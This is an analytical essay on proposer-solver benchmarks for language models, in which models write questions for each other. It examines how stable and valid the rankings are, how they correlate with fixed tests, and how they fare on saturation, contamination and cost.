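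Skill at writing hard questions seems to carry over between benchmarks. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the top three proposers in both The Token Games and MathDuels, despite the different prompts, question formats and scoring. Both are also strong solvers, but solving ability can't fully explain how well models write questions. In The Token Games, Claude Opus 4.7 solved more puzzles than Claude Opus 4.8 (92.0% to 88.2%), but only 17% of its own puzzles stumped its opponents, compared with 29% of Opus 4.8's.

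Marro and colleagues warn against treating proposer strength as an intrinsic capability, because the difficulty of a model's questions depends on the prompt and other details of the experiment. They consider solver strength easier to interpret, because a model that answers complex questions well is, other things being equal, more capable.

The opposing argument is that writing a good question takes abilities that answering one doesn't. Zheng and colleagues argue that a test designer has to anticipate how different models will fail and know which questions will be informative. Krishnan values the task as a test of creativity and of how accurately models assess their own abilities. Xu and colleagues weight the two roles equally in their overall rating because they consider writing problems just as important as solving them.

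These arguments support measuring proposing, but the result may still depend on the setup. A low proposer rating is especially hard to interpret. A model may write easy problems because it can't produce harder ones, because it avoids problems it might answer wrongly itself, or because it states them so clearly that the method is obvious. Until the same models rank in roughly the same order under several prompts and scoring rules, a proposer rating is best read as a measure of how well a model did at one writing task.

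## Do the rankings agree with other tests and with themselves?

Researchers can check a ranking of models by running the contest again to see whether the models finish in the same order, or by comparing the order with how well the models do on other tests. A ranking can stay the same when the contest is repeated and still disagree with other tests.

### Running the tournament again

In the October 2026 version of The Token Games, Henniger and Poesia ran every pairing three times. They count A against B and B against A as separate pairings because one model has to propose first, which makes 306 pairings for the 18 entrants. In 61% of them, all three duels had the same result. In 17.6%, each model beat the other at least once. In the remaining 21%, the results varied only between a draw and a win for the same model. If a coin flip had decided every duel, only 25% of the pairings would have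 had three identical results.

The two weakest entrants, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder, improve these figures. More than 90% of their pairings had identical results, presumably because both models nearly always lost. Without them, just over half of the pairings had identical results and 22.5% had a reversal.

The overall ranking is much steadier than the individual duels. Each of the three repetitions amounts to a complete tournament, and their rankings agree at 0.95. Every model plays 34 duels per tournament, so good and bad luck mostly cancel out. The variation in results within pairings suggests that luck typically changes a model's total by one or two points out of 34.

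Marro and colleagues instead checked consistency by fitting their ratings to four fifths of the questions and predicting the results on the remaining fifth. They repeated this with a different fifth each time until they had covered every question. The predictions were right 92.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for always predicting that the solver wins.

Most of this success comes from the gap between their four stronger and four weaker models. A simple rule predicts that the solver wins unless one of the four weaker models is answering a question from one of the four stronger ones. Based on the published win rates, this rule is right 91.5% of the time. The ratings have a somewhat better Brier score than a forecast that uses only the two groups (0.061 against about 0.074), so they contain a little information about differences within each group.

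### Do other solvers find the same puzzles hard?

Henniger and Poesia also ranked the proposers in The Token Games by how often the three solvers outside the duels failed each proposer's valid puzzles. This ranking correlated at 0.99 with the one from the duels. The two differ only in three pairs of neighbors that swap places, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at its low reasoning setting. This suggests that proposers didn't rank high in the duels just because their opponents happened to be bad at their kind of puzzle.

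This is strong evidence that the puzzles' difficulty doesn't depend on which models faced them, although one of the three solvers, Grok 4 Fast, was also a contestant. It is weaker evidence about the match ratings, because those also depend on invalid puzzles and the three solvers saw only valid ones.

Neither check shows that the ranking measures reasoning. Trapdoor questions would give stable results too, because they would defeat both the outside solvers and the opponents in every repeat.

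### How well do the rankings match other tests?

To find out whether their ratings reflect ability outside the duels, Henniger and Poesia compared them with public scores on five fixed tests. Besides Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and SWE-Bench Pro, these were ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and TextQuests, in which models play text adventure games. Not every entrant had a score on every test. These are the rank correlations:

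| Fixed test | Models | Match rating | 95% interval | Solver rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 0.69 | 0.26–0.91 | 0.82 |
| ARC-AGI | 13 | 0.84 | 0.50–0.97 | 0.90 |
| GPQA Diamond | 17 | 0.77 | 0.42–0.93 | 0.87 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14 | 0.72 | 0.36–0.90 | 0.68 |
| TextQuests | 14 | 0.77 | 0.31–0.96 | 0.87 |

The intervals are for the match ratings, and they are wide. The true agreement with Humanity's Last Exam, for example, could be anywhere from weak to very strong. On every test except SWE-Bench Pro, the solver ratings agree with the test's results better than the match ratings do. The match ratings depend mostly on proposing.

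Comparing the match, proposer and solver ratings with each of the five tests gives 15 correlations, and some could look significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by multiplying each p-value by 15. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least this strong if the two rankings were unrelated.) Henniger and Poesia write that all 15 correlations survive this correction, but their detailed figures show that five don't. These are the match and proposer ratings' correlations with Humanity's Last Exam and all three correlations with SWE-Bench Pro. The p-value for match ratings and Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, rises from 0.0065 to 0.098, above the usual limit of 0.05.

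All 15 do remain significant under the milder Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings rather than the chance of making even one. The error matters little because the match and proposer ratings put the models in nearly the same order, so the 15 tests aren't separate and Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. Significance also shows only that a correlation is probably above zero, which is a low bar for rankings of language models.

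The first version of the experiment, from February 2026, agreed less well with Humanity's Last Exam. The correlation across all ten models was 0.36. It rose to 0.58 when Henniger and Poesia left out GPT-5.2, which came last in their duels but third on the exam. They suspected that the public exam score came from a higher reasoning setting than they had used. GPT-5.2 did well in MathDuels at a high setting, which gives their explanation some support. Still, leaving out the model that fits worst after seeing the results will usually raise a correlation.

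The change from 0.58 to 0.69 doesn't show that the method improved. For the later figure, Henniger and Poesia replaced nearly all the models, ran more and longer duels, and took the exam scores from a different leaderboard. Chance alone could also explain the difference, because the earlier figure is based on only nine models and has an approximate 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.9.

Han and colleagues report higher correlations for SepaRank, based on 11 models at their lowest reasoning settings. The correlation is 0.61 with GSM-Symbolic (school arithmetic problems), 0.70 with AIME (a mathematics competition), 0.90 with Humanity's Last Exam, 0.91 with GPQA Diamond and 0.95 with WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). By a standard approximation, the confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.9 for the lowest correlation and from about 0.8 to 0.99 for the highest. Han and colleagues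 call their results preliminary.

Marro and colleagues compared their solver ratings with scores on three 2025 mathematics competitions and found correlations of 0.85 with AIME, 0.83 with BRUMO and 0.82 with HMMT. The 95% interval for AIME, 0.74 to 0.95, is narrow for a comparison of eight models because Marro and colleagues resampled the questions but kept the same models every time. Henniger and Poesia resampled the models, which is more useful because it indicates whether the agreement would hold for other models. An AIME interval that accounted for the choice of models would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.97.

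Fixed tests don't agree perfectly with each other either. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports Kendall correlations of about 0.62 to 0.71 between AIME 2024 and other mathematics tests, and 0.85 between two tests of general reasoning. Marro and colleagues' Kendall correlations, 0.66 to 0.71, are similar to those for AIME. Kendall values are usually lower than Spearman values, so for comparison with the Spearman values in the table above, 0.62 to 0.85 would correspond to roughly 0.8 to 0.97. By that standard, the match ratings from The Token Games agree with fixed tests slightly less than fixed tests agree with each other, though the comparison is rough because the models differ.

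The new benchmarks can also be checked against each other. Seven models took part in both The Token Games and MathDuels. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.61 for solving and, counting only valid puzzles, 0.64 for proposing. Seven models are too few to rule out chance, however, and the reasoning settings may have differed.

### How a wide field raises the correlation

The entrants in The Token Games range from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5. Almost any test of ability would rank GPT-5.5 above GPT-4o, and every such easy comparison raises the correlation between two tests. People who consult a ranking usually want to know the order of the best models, but two tests can correlate highly overall and still disagree completely about that order.

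Suppose two tests rank the same 14 models. They agree exactly on places 6 to 14 but put the top five in opposite orders:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place on the first test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Place on the second test | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Difference squared | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |

Spearman's correlation for *n* models without ties is 1 − 6*S*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Here *S* is 40 and *n* is 14, so the correlation is 0.91. That is higher than any of the match-rating correlations from The Token Games, but the correlation for the top five models alone is −1.

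The real data leave the same possibility open. Among the five top-rated models in The Token Games, the correlation with match rating is about 0.1 for Humanity's Last Exam, 0.3 for ARC-AGI, 0.2 for GPQA Diamond, −0.2 for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.4 for TextQuests. The agreement across 13 to 17 models therefore provides almost no support for the order at the top. These low correlations don't prove that the duels rank the top models wrongly, because with five models, two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative, about half the time, and even 0.9 wouldn't be statistically significant.

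Henniger and Poesia tested whether any single model was responsible for their results by leaving out each in turn. All the correlations stayed significant. Without GPT-4o, for example, the correlation with GPQA Diamond fell only from 0.77 to 0.72. This rules out dependence on one extreme model, but the remaining models still cover a wide range of ability.

The problem is more severe in Marro and colleagues' experiment, where the four stronger models scored 89% to 96% on AIME and the four weaker ones 6% to 20%. If two tests agreed on which four models were stronger but ordered the models at random within each group, their rank correlation would still average 0.76. The reported correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 are only slightly higher. Among the four stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5 ranks second by solver rating but has the lowest score on both AIME and HMMT.

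The choice of models can change the sign of the correlation between two tests. *BenchScope* (2026) compares scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, with scores on MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories. Among 188 mostly well-known models, the rank correlation is −0.64, so models that are better at one tend to be worse at the other. Across models of widely different sizes, the correlation is about +0.5, because larger models generally do better on both.

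Two good tests can also seem unrelated when the models being compared have similar scores. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), all the models scored between 90% and 95% on one category of tasks, and the correlations with other benchmarks were low because such small differences are partly noise. The weak agreement among the top five models in The Token Games may have the same cause.

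Even a high correlation doesn't show what a test measures. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, published in September 2026, analyzed 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks and found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. Results on the reasoning benchmarks, which included GPQA and MATH, mostly followed the general reasoning dimension, and so did results on BBQ, a test meant to measure social bias.

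*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Rankings on knowledge tests correlated with rankings on reasoning tests about as strongly as rankings on tests of the same ability correlated with each other. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, sharing an answer format predicted agreement better than measuring the same thing did.

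The correlation of 0.77 between The Token Games and TextQuests may therefore exist only because both tests favor models that are better in general, so it doesn't show that The Token Games measures skill at adventure games.

### Redundant if it agrees, unproven if it doesn't

If a new benchmark's rankings agree with those of older benchmarks, it seems redundant, but if they disagree, the comparison can't show which is right. Desai and colleagues point out that hardly any benchmarks have been properly validated, so a new one can usually be compared only with others that may themselves be invalid.

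Han and colleagues extracted a single factor from models' scores on many benchmarks, roughly equivalent to general intelligence in people. In a run with reasoning enabled, SepaRank correlated with this factor at 0.95, more strongly than most of the fixed tests did. But MMLU-Pro, an ordinary fixed test, also reached 0.95, so by this measure the tournament adds no information beyond what MMLU-Pro provides.

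Henniger and Poesia answer that they want to complement existing benchmarks, not replace them, and that they got this agreement without anyone writing questions. They also expect that the rankings may diverge as models invent puzzles less like the ones people write. This is a fair answer to the objection that the duels are redundant, but if the rankings do diverge, today's correlations won't show whether the duels still measure reasoning.

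Marro and colleagues want agreement for a more ambitious reason. Their protocol is meant for a time when people can no longer write good tests, so they need to check it while such tests still exist. If it ranks models correctly where the answer is known, that is some reason to trust it when the answer is unknown. But this may not hold if conditions change, for example if models start making mistakes that neither critics nor judges can spot. The fixed tests may also already have been too easy for this check. The four stronger models scored between 82% and 98% on the three competitions, and two or three of them were almost tied on AIME and HMMT, so those scores are weak evidence for or against any order among them.

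Xu and colleagues treat disagreement with solver-only tests as a benefit, arguing that such tests miss differences that appear when models also write the problems. That may be true, but a faulty measure of how well models write problems would also disagree with solver-only tests.

It is also risky to count both agreement and disagreement with fixed tests in the benchmark's favor. In their first version, Henniger and Poesia concluded that the duels measure reasoning because solver results agreed with fixed tests, and that proposing is a distinct skill because proposer results agreed less. Across all ten models, solver results correlated with Humanity's Last Exam at 0.48 and proposer results at 0.35, which are far too close to tell apart with so few models. The October results show the same pattern on four of the five tests, which makes a real difference more likely. But the penalty for invalid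 puzzles could also produce this pattern, since no fixed test penalizes a model for misjudging its own questions.

### Predicting results outside tests

Researchers can resolve the dilemma by comparing both kinds of test with something that neither defines, such as how well the models do real work. Suppose a proposer-solver benchmark ranks model A above model B, and a fixed test ranks B above A. If people give both models the same hundred jobs and A does more of them well, that counts in favor of the proposer-solver benchmark. Many such cases would show whether its ratings improve a forecast of real work that already uses the fixed test. If they do, the proposer-solver benchmark isn't redundant, and its disagreements with the fixed test are informative.

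*RehearsalBench* (2026) comes closer to this standard, although it isn't a proposer-solver benchmark. It tests whether models can predict the effects of changing a company. The researchers compared its ranking of 12 models with how well the same models predicted the results of real company changes. They set five criteria for agreement in advance, so they couldn't choose a favorable measure afterwards. The comparison met all five, and the rank correlation was 0.92.

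Even this result has some of the weaknesses described above. The same five models led both rankings and the same three trailed, but the models in fourth to eighth place on real changes were almost tied. Claude Sonnet came second on the benchmark and fifth on real changes. Leaving out two changes at US banks lowered the correlation to 0.73. A separate test of whether the models differed at all in how well they predicted real changes gave a p-value of 0.07, which is only weak evidence of a difference.

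A comparable study of a proposer-solver benchmark would need enough real tasks to separate models that are close in ability, since fixed tests can already separate models as far apart as GPT-4o and GPT-5.5. The researchers would have to publish their predictions before collecting the results and use the same reasoning settings in the duels and on the real tasks. They should also report how well a trivial predictor, such as each model's release date, predicts the same results. If newer models are usually better, release date would predict the results well too, and a tournament is worth running only if it predicts them better.

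## Does the format avoid the faults of fixed test sets?

A tournament that predicts performance on real work no better than a fixed test could still be worth running if it stayed useful for longer, resisted leaks into training data or cost less. Tournament developers claim all three advantages. Henniger and Poesia write on the website of The Token Games that the benchmark "cannot be saturated", because stronger models can always design puzzles that current models can't solve.

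### Can a contest run out of hard questions?

The best evidence for that claim is that the duels spread the leading models further apart than two fixed test sets do. In October 2026, the duel ratings of the top five covered 29% of the range between the worst entrant and the best, compared with 7% on GPQA Diamond and 16% on Humanity's Last Exam.

Part of this difference comes from the percentage scale, which makes large improvements near the top look small. A model that goes from 98% to 99% makes half as many errors but gains only one point. On the Elo scale, the same step is worth about 122 points, while a step from 50% to 51% is worth about 7. The top five scores on GPQA Diamond run from 92.0% to 94.1%. If those 2.1 points are 7% of the range, the lowest score is about 64%, and converting the scores to Elo would raise the top five's share of the range to about 15%.

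GPT-5.4's large lead over GPT-5.5 probably also accounts for much of the 29%, so the figure overstates the gaps among the four models ranked below GPT-5.4.

The solver results look much more like those of a saturated test. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of its opponents' valid puzzles, and GPT-5.5 answered 97.6%. The best model in any such contest faces questions only from weaker proposers, so its solver score will tend to be near the maximum, and only its proposer score can show how far ahead it is.

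The contest will therefore stay useful only if proposers improve as fast as solvers, which they roughly have so far. Opponents solved 79.5% of valid puzzles in the February 2026 version and 77.4% in the October one. The comparison is fairer without the weakest solvers (GPT-5.2 at its default setting in February, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder in October). The rest solved about 83% of valid puzzles both times, although nearly all the models had changed. The October duels were longer, which may have helped the proposers a little, since later puzzles tend to be harder.

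The supply of hard puzzles depends on a few models, though. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 55% of the puzzles that stumped an opponent. Even the strongest proposers have trouble stumping the strongest solvers. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 played 84 rounds against each other. In the whole tournament, GPT-5.4 failed to solve five valid puzzles and GPT-5.5 failed to solve 12, so at most 17 of those 84 rounds ended with one model stumping the other. The rest were draws or were decided by an invalid puzzle.

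If every contestant were this good, the duels would mostly measure how often models answer their own puzzles incorrectly. Once they stopped making such mistakes, nearly every duel would be a draw, and the ratings would no longer separate the models even though no score was near 100%. Draws are the right result for equally able models, but a slightly better model might also draw, because to win it needs a puzzle that it can solve and its rival can't, and it may not find one in seven tries. A trapdoor question would still win the round, but it wouldn't show better reasoning.

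This format can always show when a new model is far ahead, which isn't true of a fixed test with a maximum score. But models that are close together can still become impossible to rank, so the claim that the format can't be saturated is too strong.

### Do new models bring harder problems?

Xu and colleagues offer more direct evidence that the problems get harder as the contestants get stronger. They looked at how three older leading models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5) did on problems written by the two strongest newcomers to MathDuels (Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4). Of the newcomers' problems, 27.6% went unsolved by at least one of the three older models, compared with 8.0% of the problems by the other 17 entrants.

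Xu and colleagues write that the newcomers' figure of 27.6% comes from 275 problems. That can't be right for this tournament, because the two newcomers wrote 30 problems each, or 60 together. The verifier excluded 11 problems in total, so between 49 and 60 of the newcomers' problems remained. The only fraction with a denominator in that range that rounds to 27.6% is 16 out of 58. That leaves 501 valid problems by the other entrants, and 40 of those would give the published 8.0%.

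The smaller number makes the result less precise. With 16 out of 58, the 95% interval is about 18% to 40%, whereas with 275 problems it would have been about 23% to 33%. The difference from 8.0% is still too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear that being new mattered. GPT-5.4 mini and MiniMax M2.7 came out in March 2026, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Xu and colleagues count them among the other 17, and both have much lower proposer ratings. The 17 also include Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at their low reasoning settings. The result shows that strong models write harder problems. If each year's best models are stronger than the previous year's, the best new entrants will keep making the contest harder, but an average new entrant may not.

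Old problems also stay in the pool. Every solver got the right answer on about 39% of the valid problems, the same ones for all of them, so roughly 3,900 of the 10,062 attempts did not help separate the models. The three older leaders all solved nearly three quarters of even the newcomers' problems. Xu and colleagues could retire the easy problems as models improve, but then new models would take a different test from the older models.

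### Does writing new questions prevent contamination?

A contest that produces new questions every time has an advantage over a fixed test, even a secret one, because a model can't have memorized a question that didn't exist when its training ended. To run a secret test on a company's model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the company's servers, and after that their secrecy depends on the company.

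Newly written questions can still be old problems, as Fermat's equation and the Bitcoin puzzle showed. Copying from public sources gains a proposer little, since its opponents were probably trained on them too. But a developer could pay mathematicians for thousands of unpublished problems and train its model on them. The model could then pose these problems to rivals that have never seen anything like them, and it would look like an inventive proposer. Contamination raises a model's own score on a fixed test, but in a contest, private training data can also lower its rivals' scores.

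Developers can also prepare their models for particular opponents, because Henniger and Poesia publish the duels online, including the committed answers. Proposers have recognizable specialties. GPT-5.5 wrote 27 puzzles labeled as elliptic-curve cryptography, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 11 labeled as lambda calculus (a notation for functions), and no other entrant has a puzzle with either label. A developer could train its next model on hundreds of similar puzzles. The model might learn number theory that way and deserve its better rating, but if it learned only the tricks that its usual opponents tend to use, its rating would rise more than its ability.

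In MathDuels, a new model has to attempt the 559 existing problems, so they are a fixed test for that model. If those problems get into training data, newer models will have an unfair advantage over the models that attempted them first.

Some fixed tests withhold information to limit contamination. In Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles*, models must find the best move in 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, which Epoch AI keeps secret so that nobody can prepare for it specifically. Humanity's First Exam publishes only about 20% of its questions. These measures slow contamination, but a contest can replace its questions whenever its organizers can pay for another tournament.

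### Is it cheaper?

The October tournament cost $2,347.97, or about 18 cents per puzzle. Henniger and Poesia contrast their costs with the $500,000 prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam. They think one repetition would have been enough instead of three, which would have cut the cost to about $780.

The two figures cover different kinds of expense, and neither is the full cost of its benchmark. The $2,348 covers the fees for running the models but not the researchers' time. The prize pool paid people to write the questions once, and anyone can now use them. Testing a model on those questions costs extra, as does running each new tournament.

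The cost of the duels also depends on which models take part. GPT-5.4 cost $400.63 and Grok 4 Fast cost $1.67. Five of the 18 models accounted for 69% of the total cost, and all five were among the more capable ones. A tournament among only the best models would therefore cost more per duel.

Doubling the number of models roughly doubles the cost of a fixed test but quadruples the cost of a full tournament. At the average price so far, a single repetition with 100 entrants would cost about $25,000. A tournament with about 256 entrants and three repetitions would cost as much as the prize pool. Leaving out some pairings would lower these costs but could make the ratings misleading.

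Where a program can't check the answers, expert rulings may add to the cost, as they did for Marro and colleagues.

Even so, the duels are cheap compared with paying experts to write questions. But the saving comes from having models write the questions, which doesn't require a contest. A model can write a fixed test for much less, as two projects described below show.

### What does a fixed test do better?

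Every model that takes a fixed test answers the same questions, so researchers can settle disagreements by comparing results from different groups. In 2012, a neural network far outperformed other programs at classifying images in the ImageNet benchmark. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) credits this result with starting the "deep learning revolution". A researcher can also test a single model without paying for rival models or needing access to them.

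Scores on the same questions also stay comparable for years. If one model scored 50% on GPQA Diamond in 2024 and another scored 90% in 2026, the second got many more of the same questions right, although contamination may account for some of the gain. An Elo rating has no such fixed meaning because it depends on which other models took part.

Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, argues in a 2026 podcast that even a saturated test is informative, because it shows that models can now do that kind of task. He notes that GPQA, which dates from late 2023, took about two years to really saturate. He would choose questions whose results matter in themselves, so that nobody has to guess what a high score implies about other tasks.

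In a contest, the models choose the content. The Token Games ended up with many hash puzzles because the models were asked for difficult puzzles that a short program could check. By contrast, Surge AI designed *DAYJOB* to test whether models can review contracts, research the law and prepare filings. The best score is 41.4%, by GPT-6.2 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 26.5%. Surge AI sells data for training models, so it has an interest in finding tasks they do badly. Still, these low scores show that the best models of late 2026 haven't saturated every fixed test.

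#### Humanity's First Exam

People can choose questions for a purpose that a contest would probably miss. Humanity's First Exam (Google DeepMind, November 2026), for example, tests how reliably models do things that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues started with mistakes that users had shared on social media, sorted them by basic skill, and wrote new questions for each skill. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

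Each question had to be easy to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge to answer, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four attempts. The final test has 544 questions in groups of four.

The best models answer about 97% of these correctly, but that can still be too unreliable for automatic use. Scoring questions in groups magnifies small differences in reliability. If errors are independent, a model that is right 98% of the time gets all four questions in a group right 92% of the time, compared with 85% for a model that is right 96% of the time. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual tasks.

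The Token Games couldn't produce this result, because its puzzles contain no pictures and solvers get only one attempt at each. Even a contest with pictures might not find such questions. A proposer has to answer its own question correctly, which is hard if it has the same visual weakness as its opponents, and it isn't rewarded for writing questions that people would find easy.

The exam still has the usual weaknesses of a fixed test. Kelly and colleagues chose questions based on the failures of five models in May and June 2026, so later models may soon get nearly all of them right. The selection also puts those five at a disadvantage compared with models whose failures weren't used. Kelly and colleagues all work for Google, which has models in the ranking.

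High scores on a fixed test can also mislead people about what else a model can do. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, says that in 2020 he would have expected models that could answer half of GPQA's questions to have a much larger effect on the economy than they did.

Adamczewski's own test, MirrorCode, deals with saturation by covering a wide range of difficulty. A model has to rebuild an existing program by reading its documentation and watching it run, without seeing the code. The programs range from a few dozen lines to about 100,000, and larger ones could be added. When Epoch AI recorded the podcast, models had saturated many of the early tasks but not the hardest. A score describes how large a well-specified program a model can build, which is easier to interpret than a rating.

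### Letting a model write a fixed test

A compromise is to have a model write questions and then give the same set to everyone. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, had GPT-4 search for topics that would make good tests. They required each topic to be important, for example by having a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views. They then scored it on three measures:

- **Difficulty** is the error rate of the best model.
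- **Separability** is the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean.
- **Novelty** is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' accuracies and the accuracies that older tests would predict.

GPT-4 proposed five topics at a time and used a test model's results on each to propose harder ones. After eight rounds, Li and colleagues picked the topic with the best weighted total and had GPT-4 write a larger set of questions on it. Gemini Pro ranked 16th on one topic found this way, Fordism (the system of mass production named after Henry Ford), compared with an average rank of sixth on existing economics tests.

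A model working alone can't reliably write questions harder than it can answer, so Li and colleagues let GPT-4 use Wikipedia articles for factual questions and run Python code for mathematics, and gave the solvers neither. This is a fairer way to give the proposer an advantage than a trapdoor, because anyone can check the source of the answer. Each run cost about $15, and human reviewers found errors in about 5% of the questions.

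However, rewarding novelty can also reward wrong answers and luck, since either can produce a surprising ranking. Each trial set had only 50 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 50% would often score seven points too high or too low. With about 40 topics to choose from, some will look novel by chance. Writing a larger set on the winning topic reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't remove errors that come from the topic itself.

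*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchMaker, which needs only a description of the skill to test. A model writes a question and answer, then attempts the question several more times. If its most common answer differs from the original, it chooses between the two by comparing the reasoning behind them. BenchMaker measures difficulty by the share of attempts that disagree with the original answer, and the model uses the hardest questions so far as examples for writing harder ones.

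A set of 500 questions written by GPT-4o mini costs about $2.50, or half a cent per question. Across 21 models, scores on one such set correlated at 0.969 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a human-made test of knowledge and reasoning. With only 125 questions, the correlation was 0.898. These are Pearson correlations across models of widely varying ability, so they are weak evidence of how well the set ranks the best models.

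People checked 80 BenchMaker questions and found three with wrong answers and three that were confusing, or 7.5% in total. Faults like these matter most when comparing high-scoring models. If 7.5% of a whole test is faulty, a perfect solver might score only about 92.5%, and differences above that would depend on which models happened to match the wrong answers. The Token Games has an advantage here because a program checks every committed answer.

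Once a model-written set is frozen, it can saturate and leak like any other test set, but it is cheap enough to replace often. If evaluators gave the old and new sets to some of the same models, they could estimate how scores on the two sets compare.

### Questions nobody has answered

Real questions that people have failed to answer are another source of difficult test questions. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites, where users ask each other about subjects from mathematics to mythology. It kept those that were at least two years old, had many views and votes, and had no answers at all. Models then removed questions that were unclear, easy or impossible to judge, which left 7,685, and people chose the final 500 from these.

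Unanswered questions that people have posted online are useful in themselves, because a correct answer helps the person who asked. They also reduce the risk of contamination, since training data is unlikely to contain their answers, although someone may have answered them elsewhere.

Scoring is difficult because there is no answer key. Models first check each answer for factual and logical errors, and experts then examine those that pass. Nie and colleagues found that models' ability to judge answers improved faster than their ability to produce them, but they tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, where the correct answers are known. In August 2025, the best model's answers passed the automatic checks on 15% of the questions, and people had confirmed some of these answers as correct. Today's models would probably do better. Nie and colleagues may replace questions that someone solves, so scores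 from different versions of the benchmark won't be directly comparable.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems avoids much of this uncertainty by using unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check. The mathematician who contributes a problem also writes the program. Unlike a proposer in The Token Games, Epoch AI doesn't have to supply a solution and can wait for any model to find one.

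### Who uses these contests?

Proposer-solver benchmarks remain mostly a research idea. The latest models in The Token Games are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the latest on the published MathDuels leaderboard are from March 2026. Neither set of results includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, although a format in which models write new questions should be well suited to testing new models.

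Outside the research groups, ValyrianTech's independent *Valyrian Games Leaderboard* has models write coding challenges for each other and requires each model to solve its own challenge first. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes ranking models through head-to-head contests in chess and other games, but people invented those games, so the models don't write questions.

### Which format should an evaluator choose?

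A fixed test is better for deciding whether a model is good enough for a job. A hospital that wants to summarize patient records needs to know how often a model leaves out an allergy, and a rating of 1445 doesn't measure that. A government that sets a limit on a dangerous ability needs a test whose scores will mean the same thing next year. In both cases, people should choose the questions and check the answers, even if that is expensive.

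A company choosing among models for a narrow task, such as answering questions about its own products, could have a model write a few hundred questions from its manuals. An employee should check a sample of them before anyone trusts the scores. For the most capable models, unsolved problems are worth including despite the work of checking the answers, because a correct solution is valuable even if it doesn't change the ranking.

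A contest is most useful when several strong models are available at the same time, existing tests no longer separate them, and a program can check the answers. It is also the natural choice for studying how well models write questions. Organizers should publish the date and entrants with every rating, and start with new questions for each new generation of models.

An evaluator can also use a contest to produce a fixed test. Henniger and Poesia's tournament produced 9,231 valid puzzles, each with an answer that a program has confirmed. Many are still hard. The three solvers outside the duels solved only 2% to 35% of the puzzles GPT-5.4 wrote. An evaluator could remove the trapdoors and near-duplicates from such a collection, keep part of it secret, and give the rest to every new model without running another duel.
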